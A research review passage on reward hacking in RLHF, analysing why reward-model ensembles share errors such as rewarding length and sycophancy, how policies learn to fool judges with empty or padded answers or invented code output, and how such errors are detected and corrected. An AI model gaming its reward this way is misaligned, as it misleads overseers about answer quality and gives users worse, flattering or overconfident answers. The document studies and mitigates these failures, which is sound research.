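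Retraining worked best. The researchers cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the leading judges of 2026. The closest evidence is in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), which surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. One study searched each judge's own likely outputs for short strings that would fool it. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, it found strings that worked more than 90% of the time. That is an upper limit, since a policy may never write such strings. More realistic strings worked 27.5 to 58% of the time on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

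In the same study, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining the judge on the strings prevented the collapses, but a new search found others that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

An ensemble might do better with members that err differently. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that write out a verdict mostly err by accepting wrong answers, and that simple patterns fool them far more easily than models that output a score directly. In contrast, one maths reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Models that score each step of a solution are less promising. When researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained against one, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain had come from wording rather than better logic.

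Training with judges that reason at length before scoring may hide the problem from outside evaluators. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with ordinary judges eventually got lower scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge, while policies trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from it. The paper treats this as evidence that reasoning judges are more effective. But according to Gupta and Joshi, the policy's answers had also fooled the gold-standard judge, and those answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

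## How optimization drives different policies to the same features

A small shared slope can change a policy's answers a great deal. In simple cases, the size of the change is easy to calculate and depends on the slope, the KL weight and how much the starting policy's answers vary, but not on the number of ensemble members.

### From a slope to longer answers

The optimal policy reweights the starting policy's answers by exp(r/β). Suppose a feature φ has a normal distribution under the starting policy, with mean μ and standard deviation s_φ, and is independent of everything else that affects the score. If the score rises by b per unit of φ, the new distribution of φ is proportional to

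exp(−(φ − μ)² / (2s_φ²)) · exp(bφ / β).

This is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean:

shift in the mean = b · s_φ² / β

KL cost = shift² / (2s_φ²).

Suppose a starting policy's answers average 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with a standard deviation of 30, the score rises by 0.01 per token, and β = 0.1. Optimization then lengthens the average answer by 0.01 × 900 / 0.1 = 90 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 8,100 / 1,800 = 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten extra tokens raise the predicted chance of being preferred only from 50% to 52.5%, but the average answer is now 190 tokens long, a length that only about one in 740 of the starting policy's answers exceeded. Halving β would double the shift in length and quadruple the KL divergence.

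Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more general result that does not assume a normal distribution. They state it for a second reward model, but the same proof covers a feature φ such as length. The change in the feature's average equals its covariance with exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)] among the starting policy's answers. When β is large, this is roughly Cov(φ, r)/β. The initial change in average length therefore also reflects any real link between length and quality in those answers.

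Best-of-n has a similar effect. If length and score are jointly normal, the chosen answer's expected extra length grows with the correlation between length and score, and with how far the best of n scores is above the average. In the example, length alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.3. If everything else contributes 0.4, the total is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.6. The best of 64 answers will then be about 42 tokens longer than average, and the best of 10,000 about 69 tokens longer.

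### One member, five members or fifty

For an ensemble that averages its members' scores, b is their average slope, b̄. A single reward model with a slope of 0.01 therefore produces the same 90-token shift as an ensemble of five or fifty models whose average slope is 0.01.

Policies trained separately on each member also change in nearly the same way. If five members have slopes of 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the five policies lengthen their answers by 72 to 108 tokens. If the slopes were instead member-specific, at 0.010, −0.010, 0.005, −0.005 and 0, the separate policies would change answer length by between −90 and +90 tokens, and a policy trained on the mean would not change it.

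This comparison keeps β fixed. If developers instead train each policy to the same KL divergence, adding members can make the answers longer. Suppose quality and length each contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 to the score, and each member adds independent noise of 0.6. At 4.5 nats, the optimal policy lengthens its answers by 37 tokens with one member, 54 with five and 62 with fifty. Quality also improves, by 0.37, 0.54 and 0.62 points. Averaging reduces the noise that takes up part of the KL budget, so more of the budget goes to everything the members agree on, including their shared error.

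Policies that start out different can also end up with similar answers. When the score rises linearly with length, two policies with the same spread of lengths shift by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. The gap closes when the score has a peak. In the earlier example of a best length, quality was highest at 200 words, but a slope of 0.5 per hundred words moved the peak of the mean score to 300. The table applies this score to two starting policies, both with a standard deviation of 50 words.

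| KL weight | Policy that starts at 100 words | Policy that starts at 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 122 | 211 |
| β = 0.1 | 211 | 256 |
| β = 0.01 | 285 | 293 |

The second policy started at the best length, and hard optimization moved it more than 90 words past it.

### What an error in the score costs

Let e = r − q be the error in the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the optimal policy for r with the optimal policy for true quality q at the same β. Rearranging their formula gives the loss of true quality as

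loss = −Cov(q, exp(e/β) / E[exp(e/β)]),

where the covariance and the expectation run over the answers of the policy trained on q. A constant error cancels out. The loss is positive when the answers with the largest overestimates tend to be the worse ones.

The weights in the formula grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The paper says the loss does too, but the loss can grow more slowly or even shrink. If quality and error are jointly normal, the loss is −Cov(q, e)/β, which is only proportional to the error and to 1/β. The loss follows another pattern when there are just two possible answers. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 point, a poor one 0, and the starting policy gives each half the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the good answer.

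| Error in the score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Poor answer overrated by 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| Poor answer overrated by 1.5 | 38% | 0.7% |

Harder optimization reduces the damage from an error smaller than the real difference in quality, but greatly increases the damage from a larger one. A preference for length can easily exceed that difference because every extra token adds to the score. At 0.01 points per token, 150 tokens of padding inflate the poor answer's score by 1.5 points.

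### Beyond the preference data

Reward models learn from answers of ordinary length and format, but optimization can take a policy well outside that range. If the preference data had the same spread of lengths as the starting policy in the first example, only about 70 of 50,000 answers would be longer than 190 tokens. Reward models would then score longer answers mostly by extrapolating the trend among shorter ones.

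Suppose each token adds 0.01 to an answer's quality up to 150 tokens and nothing after that. Five ensemble members learn slopes of 0.008 to 0.012 from mostly shorter answers and apply the same slopes to longer ones. A 300-token answer is 0.5 points better than a 100-token answer, but the members score it 2.0 points higher on average. Their mean is wrong by 1.5 points, while the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.28. More labels on ordinary answers would bring the slopes closer together, which would reduce the disagreement but not the error.

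Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such extrapolation occurs in their own ensembles. They cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimated it far from the training data. Other methods that ignore distance from the training data may have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, for example by adding labels for very long summaries.

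In their experiments, pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries as training on TL;DR continued, especially when β was small or the models came from different pretraining runs. But summaries grew longer under every member, so reward models can disagree more about other features while still sharing a preference for length. A developer who saw the disagreement would learn that something was wrong, but not that the summaries were too long.

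### Errors that work on every prompt

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. If padding raises the score on every prompt, the updates from all prompts push the policy toward padding. An error that raises the score on only a few prompts is reinforced by fewer updates, and updates from other prompts may counteract them.

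In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for several problems or for all of them. The checker's error rate was the same in every run.

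Before this training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability of an accepted answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced the share to 2.5%, and accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%. At the exact optimum, the share would not change in either case, because the right answer and the accepted wrong one have the same score, so the difference comes from how training reaches its solution.

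Training makes an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average on a prompt, and less likely when it scores below. Training on prompts where a given wrong answer passes therefore raises its probability on all prompts, and training on prompts where it fails lowers it. In a simplified analysis, the wrong answer becomes more likely when the share of prompts where it passes, weighted by how often the policy gives it there, exceeds the policy's current pass rate. In a control experiment where each problem had its own copy of the transformer, it made almost no difference whether the wrong answers were shared.

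The increase to 16.0% is less reliable than the difference between the two cases. It is an average of ten runs that varied widely, and their median was below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, the share of the wrong answer accepted on every problem rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while the share of wrong answers accepted on single problems still fell in all ten. At even higher rates, the single-problem errors grew too. The experiment measured only the end of training, so it supports the idea that widely usable errors grow more but doesn't directly show that policies learn them sooner. Also, giving the same two-digit wrong answer every time is much simpler than a habit such as padding.

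The same paper compares two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of error. One removed the wrong answer accepted on every problem, and the other removed an equal number of wrong answers that were each accepted on one problem. Accuracy was higher after the first repair than after the second, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at the larger one. Counting a reward model's mistakes would therefore be a poor way to decide which to fix first.

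Errors with a common direction also did more damage in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted near misses. When it accepted those both above and below the correct answer, accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted only those on one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models' final accuracy was lower. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

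### How long a policy takes to find an error

Most reward models have several errors, which makes it hard to say when a policy starts exploiting any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by introducing a single known bias in each run. One judge scored the answers against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 points to any answer with a chosen feature, so the researchers know exactly how much the reward favors that feature.

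The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the biased and unbiased scores had separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

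| Planted feature | Dataset | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| A set format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Phrases of blessing | VerInstruct | never | not given |
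| A set format | HealthBench | never | not given |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means that it was more common in unsuccessful ones. The policy was slowest to exploit self-praise, which had the lowest ratios. When a feature is more common in good answers, training on quality also makes it more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. The researchers think the last two features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover in the available time.

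Exploitation started earlier with a larger bonus, though less than proportionally. For specific words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. For the set format on VerInstruct, the steps were 316, 301 and 262. The format was also harder to produce. When told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose main results rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge, so the order in which the features were exploited is more informative than the exact steps.

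Egashira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rewarding any answer that contained a chosen word or phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models could open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem, but rewarding "python" led them to write code and invent its output. In further runs with many phrases, common phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded, but rare phrases associated with right answers could still spread, which fits the pattern of the odds ratios.

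Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which error a policy would exploit first. They calculated the "exposure" of 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The kind exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling either factor roughly halved that time.

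The researchers had to add these answers to the policy's earlier training data, because the unmodified policy produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts. Three control runs without the added answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. Few answers to a hard prompt earn a reward, so GRPO gives each rewarded answer about 2.6 times as much weight as on the easy prompts. This may help explain why the judges in Zhou's experiments caused the most trouble when the policy was often wrong.

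Exposure also suggests how an ensemble would change what a policy finds. If every judge must accept an answer, an error has no exposure when only one judge makes it, but keeps its full exposure when all of them make it on the same answers. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, because they trained against one judge at a time, but they repeated four runs with one kind of answer blocked. In two of those runs, they blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy exploited another kind instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

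### What limits convergence

In the length example, raising the KL weight β from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the shift from 90 tokens to 30. But a larger β can also lower accuracy, as Li and colleagues found when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. Training without a KL penalty nearly eliminated those answers. With β = 0.3, their share did not change, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The starting policy also limits convergence, because reweighting can only favour answers that the policy already gives. If the standard deviation of length in the first example were 15 tokens instead of 30, the shift would be 22.5 tokens instead of 90. A policy that almost never uses a feature may not learn to use it more during a normal run, even if every ensemble member rewards it. Ordinary answers are often long or contain lists, so this limit offers little protection against errors that reward those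 features. Two policies whose typical answers differ greatly may also exploit different errors first, even when trained against the same ensemble.

In the example, 90 tokens is the most any method could add to average length at 4.5 nats. PPO and similar methods fall short of the optimum, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured that shortfall in scores, not features, so their results don't show whether these methods also add less length.

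Stopping early helps most against errors that take a long time to discover. In the planted-bias runs, stopping at step 60 would have prevented all six cases of exploitation, and stopping at step 300 would have prevented three. Without planted biases, developers don't know when exploitation will begin. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought.

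## Detecting and correcting an error that no member disputes

The members' scores can't reveal an error that all of them share, so finding one requires information from outside the ensemble. Developers can ask people to vote on edited answers, measure how the policy's writing changes, compare scores with known correct answers, or use a judge that wasn't involved in the training. Each of these checks misses some errors. Correcting an error is often easier than finding it, but the correction can introduce a different fault.

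### Votes on edited answers

Comparing scores on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in one edited feature, comes closest to measuring a member's error slope b_m directly. If people consider the two versions equally good, any consistent gap between the member's scores for them is error, and dividing that gap by the size of the edit gives b_m. Testing every member this way also shows whether they share the error.

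Collecting human judgements on a feature doesn't cost much. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid voters a dollar per judgement and collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs, or about $300 per feature. Using 1,000 pairs would cut the margin of error on a win rate from about 10 percentage points to about 3.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to think of the feature first. Wang and others (2026) automated this step in an audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe. Wang's team rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the scores from Skywork's Llama 8B reward model with a strong judge's preferences. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the feature, while the judge preferred answers without it. These features included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details.

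Few developers would have thought to test for triple spaces. Developers could list possible shared errors by running the same search on every member of an ensemble and keeping only the features that all of them reward. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The search would still miss any error that the judge shares with the members, just as human votes miss any error that people share with the members.

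### Changes in the policy's answers

Counting words, lists and hedges during training takes almost no compute and doesn't rely on any scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found the five faults they reported by comparing the policies' outputs in this way. One warning sign is a policy that produces much more of one of these features than the preferred answers in its training data contain, as the T5 policies did with lists.

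The size of the change also gives a rough estimate of the slope. In the simple model of the previous section, average length shifts by b̄ · s_φ² / β, so

b̄ ≈ β · shift / s_φ².

This estimate includes any credit that longer answers deserve, and it will be too low if training stops short of the optimum.

Confidence and agreement take more work to track. Hedging less does no harm if the policy has also become more accurate, so a developer has to compare the policy's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers. To test for agreement, a developer can push back on the policy's answers and record how often it abandons a correct one. Averages can hide a problem with either, just as a policy that pads half of its answers and cuts the other half short may have the same average length as before.

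Tracking shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they have improved. For that, a developer needs some measure of quality.

### Known correct answers

A known correct answer is the strongest check where one exists, and a policy may need very few. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the run in which a policy acted as its own judge and its accuracy on maths problems eventually collapsed. This time they put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a fixed share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the judge had answers for 10% of the problems, and slipped only slightly when it had answers for 1%.

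The researchers' explanation is that a few checkable examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Using log-probabilities as rewards may also have helped. Once the policy has found a template that the judge wrongly accepts, the judge gives "Yes" a probability close to 1 for nearly every answer, and the rewards for different answers to a problem differ by only a few hundredths. When the judge has the correct answer, it may give "Yes" a probability of 1% for a wrong answer, which makes the reward −4.6. One such problem can then influence training as much as 99 others on which the rewards differ by 0.05.

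If so, 1% might not be enough with standard GRPO, which rescales the differences within each group of answers to a similar size. Rentschler and Roberts left out that step. The template's generality probably also helped, because an answer that fails on some problems can become less likely on all of them, as in the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues.

These runs covered grade-school maths and a single judge. The researchers did not combine known answers with their ensemble of four judges, which had also collapsed. Known answers to maths problems may also do little about an error that appears only in other conversations, such as flattery of a user's poem.

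Checking answers against a key also produces errors, mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare a final answer with a key are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a maths answer, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct maths answers and 42 to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the programs had usually rejected these because of language, formatting or notation. If every member gives such an answer a high score, the members will appear to share an error when the checker is wrong. A developer should therefore read a sample of the disagreements between the members and the checker before correcting anything.

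### One more judge

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often ask a separate judge to compare answers from before and after training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that the policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge that evaluated them, which is a reason not to rely on this comparison.

A separate judge is therefore better at detecting reward hacking than at ruling it out. Suppose that half of all training runs end in reward hacking, and that the judge reports an improvement after 95% of the honest runs and 70% of the hacked ones. A reported improvement then lowers the chance of hacking only from 50% to 42%, while a reported decline raises it to 86%.

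A judge's error rate can also depend on which answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Testing it only on the weak model's answers would have made it look far more reliable than it was on the strong model's. A developer can have people check the judge on a sample of the trained policy's answers, and can give the judge information the ensemble lacked, such as a source document or the correct answer. Removing information the ensemble used can also help. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel reversed its verdict when it graded without the rubric.

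### What a correction does to an ensemble

A correction can remove the shared error without fixing every member exactly. Suppose outside checks show that the ensemble's average slope on length is 0.3 per hundred words, and the five members' slopes range from 0.2 to 0.4. Subtracting 0.3φ from every member's score, where φ is length in hundreds of words, leaves slopes between −0.1 and 0.1. The mean no longer rewards padding, and the remaining errors are member-specific.

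But if the developer overestimates the average slope and subtracts 0.5φ, all five slopes become negative, so every member now rewards short answers. Something similar probably happened in the newer reward models that penalized verbose maths solutions.

There are three common places to make the correction: in the training data, in the reward model's internal activations, or in the finished scores.

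### Adding training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for flattery.

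The result is mixed because, in every new pair, the feature appears only in the losing answer. Training on these pairs lowers the feature's slope without indicating how far it should fall. This suits jargon and padding but not structure, which people liked about as much as the reward models did. A better set would also include pairs in which the answer with the feature should win.

### Removing a direction

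Fein and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations. This failed for agreement with the user but worked much better for length and hedging. In DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length across the answers in RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. After the correction for hedging, every reward model preferred direct answers on questions it got right and hedged answers on questions it got wrong, which is close to the ideal ranking described earlier. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections, 69.3% after the one for length, and 70.1% after the one for hedging.

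The best correction strength differed between models, so correcting every member at full strength would have helped one and harmed the other. Fully removing the directions linked to stated confidence raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI's model. Removing only half of each direction raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.33.

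### Recalibrating the scores

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) adjusted a reward model's scores without retraining the model or needing access to its internals. Their method fits a smooth curve of score against length over a large set of answers, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. It assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

Lamparth and colleagues tested recalibration and direction removal on the same five reward models. Each model chose the best of 64 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and the corrected model's win rate against the uncorrected one on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval.

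| Reward model | Correlation before | Direction removed | Recalibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

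Recalibration cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 with all prompts pooled, but among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter ones. AllenAI's model had previously disagreed with the three Skywork models, so the correction created a shared error.

The recalibration fails because scores follow a different trend across prompts than among answers to the same prompt. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 per hundred words across all answers, mostly because some prompts call for long answers, but by only 0.2 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend leaves a slope of −0.3 among the answers the policy chooses between. The error went the other way on maths problems, and all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. The overall trend there probably slopes down, since hard problems tend to get long solutions and low scores.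 AllenAI's model chose a correct solution for 71.5% of the problems before recalibration and 67.9% after it. Fitting the curve within prompts should avoid this.

Direction removal did better and produced small gains in four of the five models, but AllenAI's model lost more often than it won. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

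### BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues released BiasReducer in September 2026. It edits only the last layer of a reward model, a list of weights w that turns the activations h into a score, r = w · h + constant. The method first learns to detect features such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging and agreement in the activations. For each feature a, it computes C_a, the covariance between the activations and the detector's output, and changes the weights to

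w_a = w − λ · (w · C_a / C_a · C_a) · C_a.

Setting λ = 1 removes the whole component of w along C_a. The researchers set λ separately for each feature, choosing the value that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a fixed amount.

For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top few edits. This step conveniently needs no preference labels, but the scores alone can't show whether they vary with a feature because the reward model overrates it or because good answers tend to have it.

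Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with people's choices, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The better of two retraining methods gained between 4 and 5 points on each test. But in the hard part of RM-Bench and in the Arena set, the better answer always has the less appealing style. A reward model that now penalized appealing style would do well on both, so these gains don't rule out overcorrection.

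The tests on policies are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO against a Mistral reward model, before and after editing it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality, 1 to 10 | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
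| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited reward model, both policies were less verbose and less sycophantic, and quality was higher for Qwen and the same for Llama. The quality ratings come from one judge, so they have the weakness described above.

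### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Correcting one feature can make another one worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it with a plain length penalty. They trained a Llama 3.2 3B policy with GRPO against Skywork's Llama 8B reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ, then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA).

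| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

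The larger penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, and did not change multiple-choice accuracy. But accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by 4 and became less predictive of which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of this. Agreement under pushback showed no clear trend. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

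The researchers argue that hedging takes words and already lowers reward model scores, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping it. This fits the rise in confidence but doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, which accounts for most of the growth in overconfidence. The researchers did not test whether the policy's answers relied more on confidence to raise the score, or whether it refused more questions. The four runs at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% interval of 29 to 52% for open-ended accuracy. The evidence that the penalty caused harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

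The side effect can be excessive caution instead of overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and others (2025), who trained three other policies using PPO with a similar penalty. Judged quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. Miao and others showed this with examples but did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

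### Why tests on fixed answers can't detect substitution

The simple model of optimization shows how a length penalty can change other features. If length, confidence and quality are jointly normal among the starting policy's answers, and the score is linear in them, subtracting c points per unit of length changes the optimal policy's averages by

change in confidence = −c · Cov(length, confidence) / β

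change in quality = −c · Cov(length, quality) / β.

If hedged answers tend to be longer, length has a negative covariance with confidence, so the length penalty raises confidence. With a correlation of −0.2, shortening answers by one standard deviation raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. In this model, the size of the change depends on which features are correlated in the starting policy's answers, not on how much the reward model favours confidence.

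Lamparth and colleagues use this fact to prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and change only the starting policy. The table gives a version of their example with c = β = 1 and every standard deviation equal to 1. The other feature, like length, has no effect on quality in itself.

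| Correlation of length with other feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in other feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if it uses their true quality. The paper counts a change in the other feature as substitution whether the feature becomes more or less common.

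The one exception is when the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known. A developer can then weight each answer by exp(r/β) to predict what the optimal policy will do. This prediction becomes unreliable when optimization moves the policy far from its start. For the 90-token shift in the earlier example, 50,000 sampled answers would carry about as much information as six.

Accuracy tests also don't measure the size of the scores. A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking of answers the same but affects training in the same way as doubling β. Answers may then lengthen less only because the policy moved less, and the developer may think the correction fixed the error.

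Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers selected by best-of-n, and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. These correlations are high enough for weeding out poor reward models, but not for certifying a correction.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own retests. Twelve others reported that policies improved but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

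### Length and agreement in the same representation

Some features may be hard to correct separately because the reward model represents them in similar ways. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that answers exploiting a reward model's preference for length lie in nearly the same region of its activations as answers exploiting its preference for agreement. A detector trained on one kind of answer also recognized the other, and a policy trained to exploit only one preference learned to exploit both.

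One detector might catch both padding and sycophancy, which could help, but an edit aimed at length may also change how the reward model treats agreement. The direction of that side effect is hard to predict. Beigi and colleagues found that padding and sycophancy rose together. But Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, and found that the answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore reduce sycophancy in one setting and increase it in another.

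### Testing a correction on a policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the policies it produces:

1. Optimize a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, using best-of-n or a short training run.
2. Measure the change in true quality with known answers or a judge that doesn't use the same rubric or other specification as the reward.
3. Measure the change in features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and agreement with the user.
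4. Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction, to show whether their scale changed.
5. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

If quality falls, they suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed useful information along with the error, and adjusting its strength won't help. For corrections fitted to data, they also suggest comparing versions fitted to human and AI preferences, since length and agreement may be correlated differently in the two.

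For an ensemble, the developer should run this test on the combined score, because the policy will optimize that score. Testing each member as well would show whether the correction has left them with member-specific errors or a new shared one.

BiasReducer's policy experiments already meet several of these conditions. They use two model families and a separate judge, and they measure both verbosity and sycophancy. But the main results omit confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that revealed the damage from the length penalty. Even a correction that passes the whole test may have moved the error to an unmeasured feature, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features tested.
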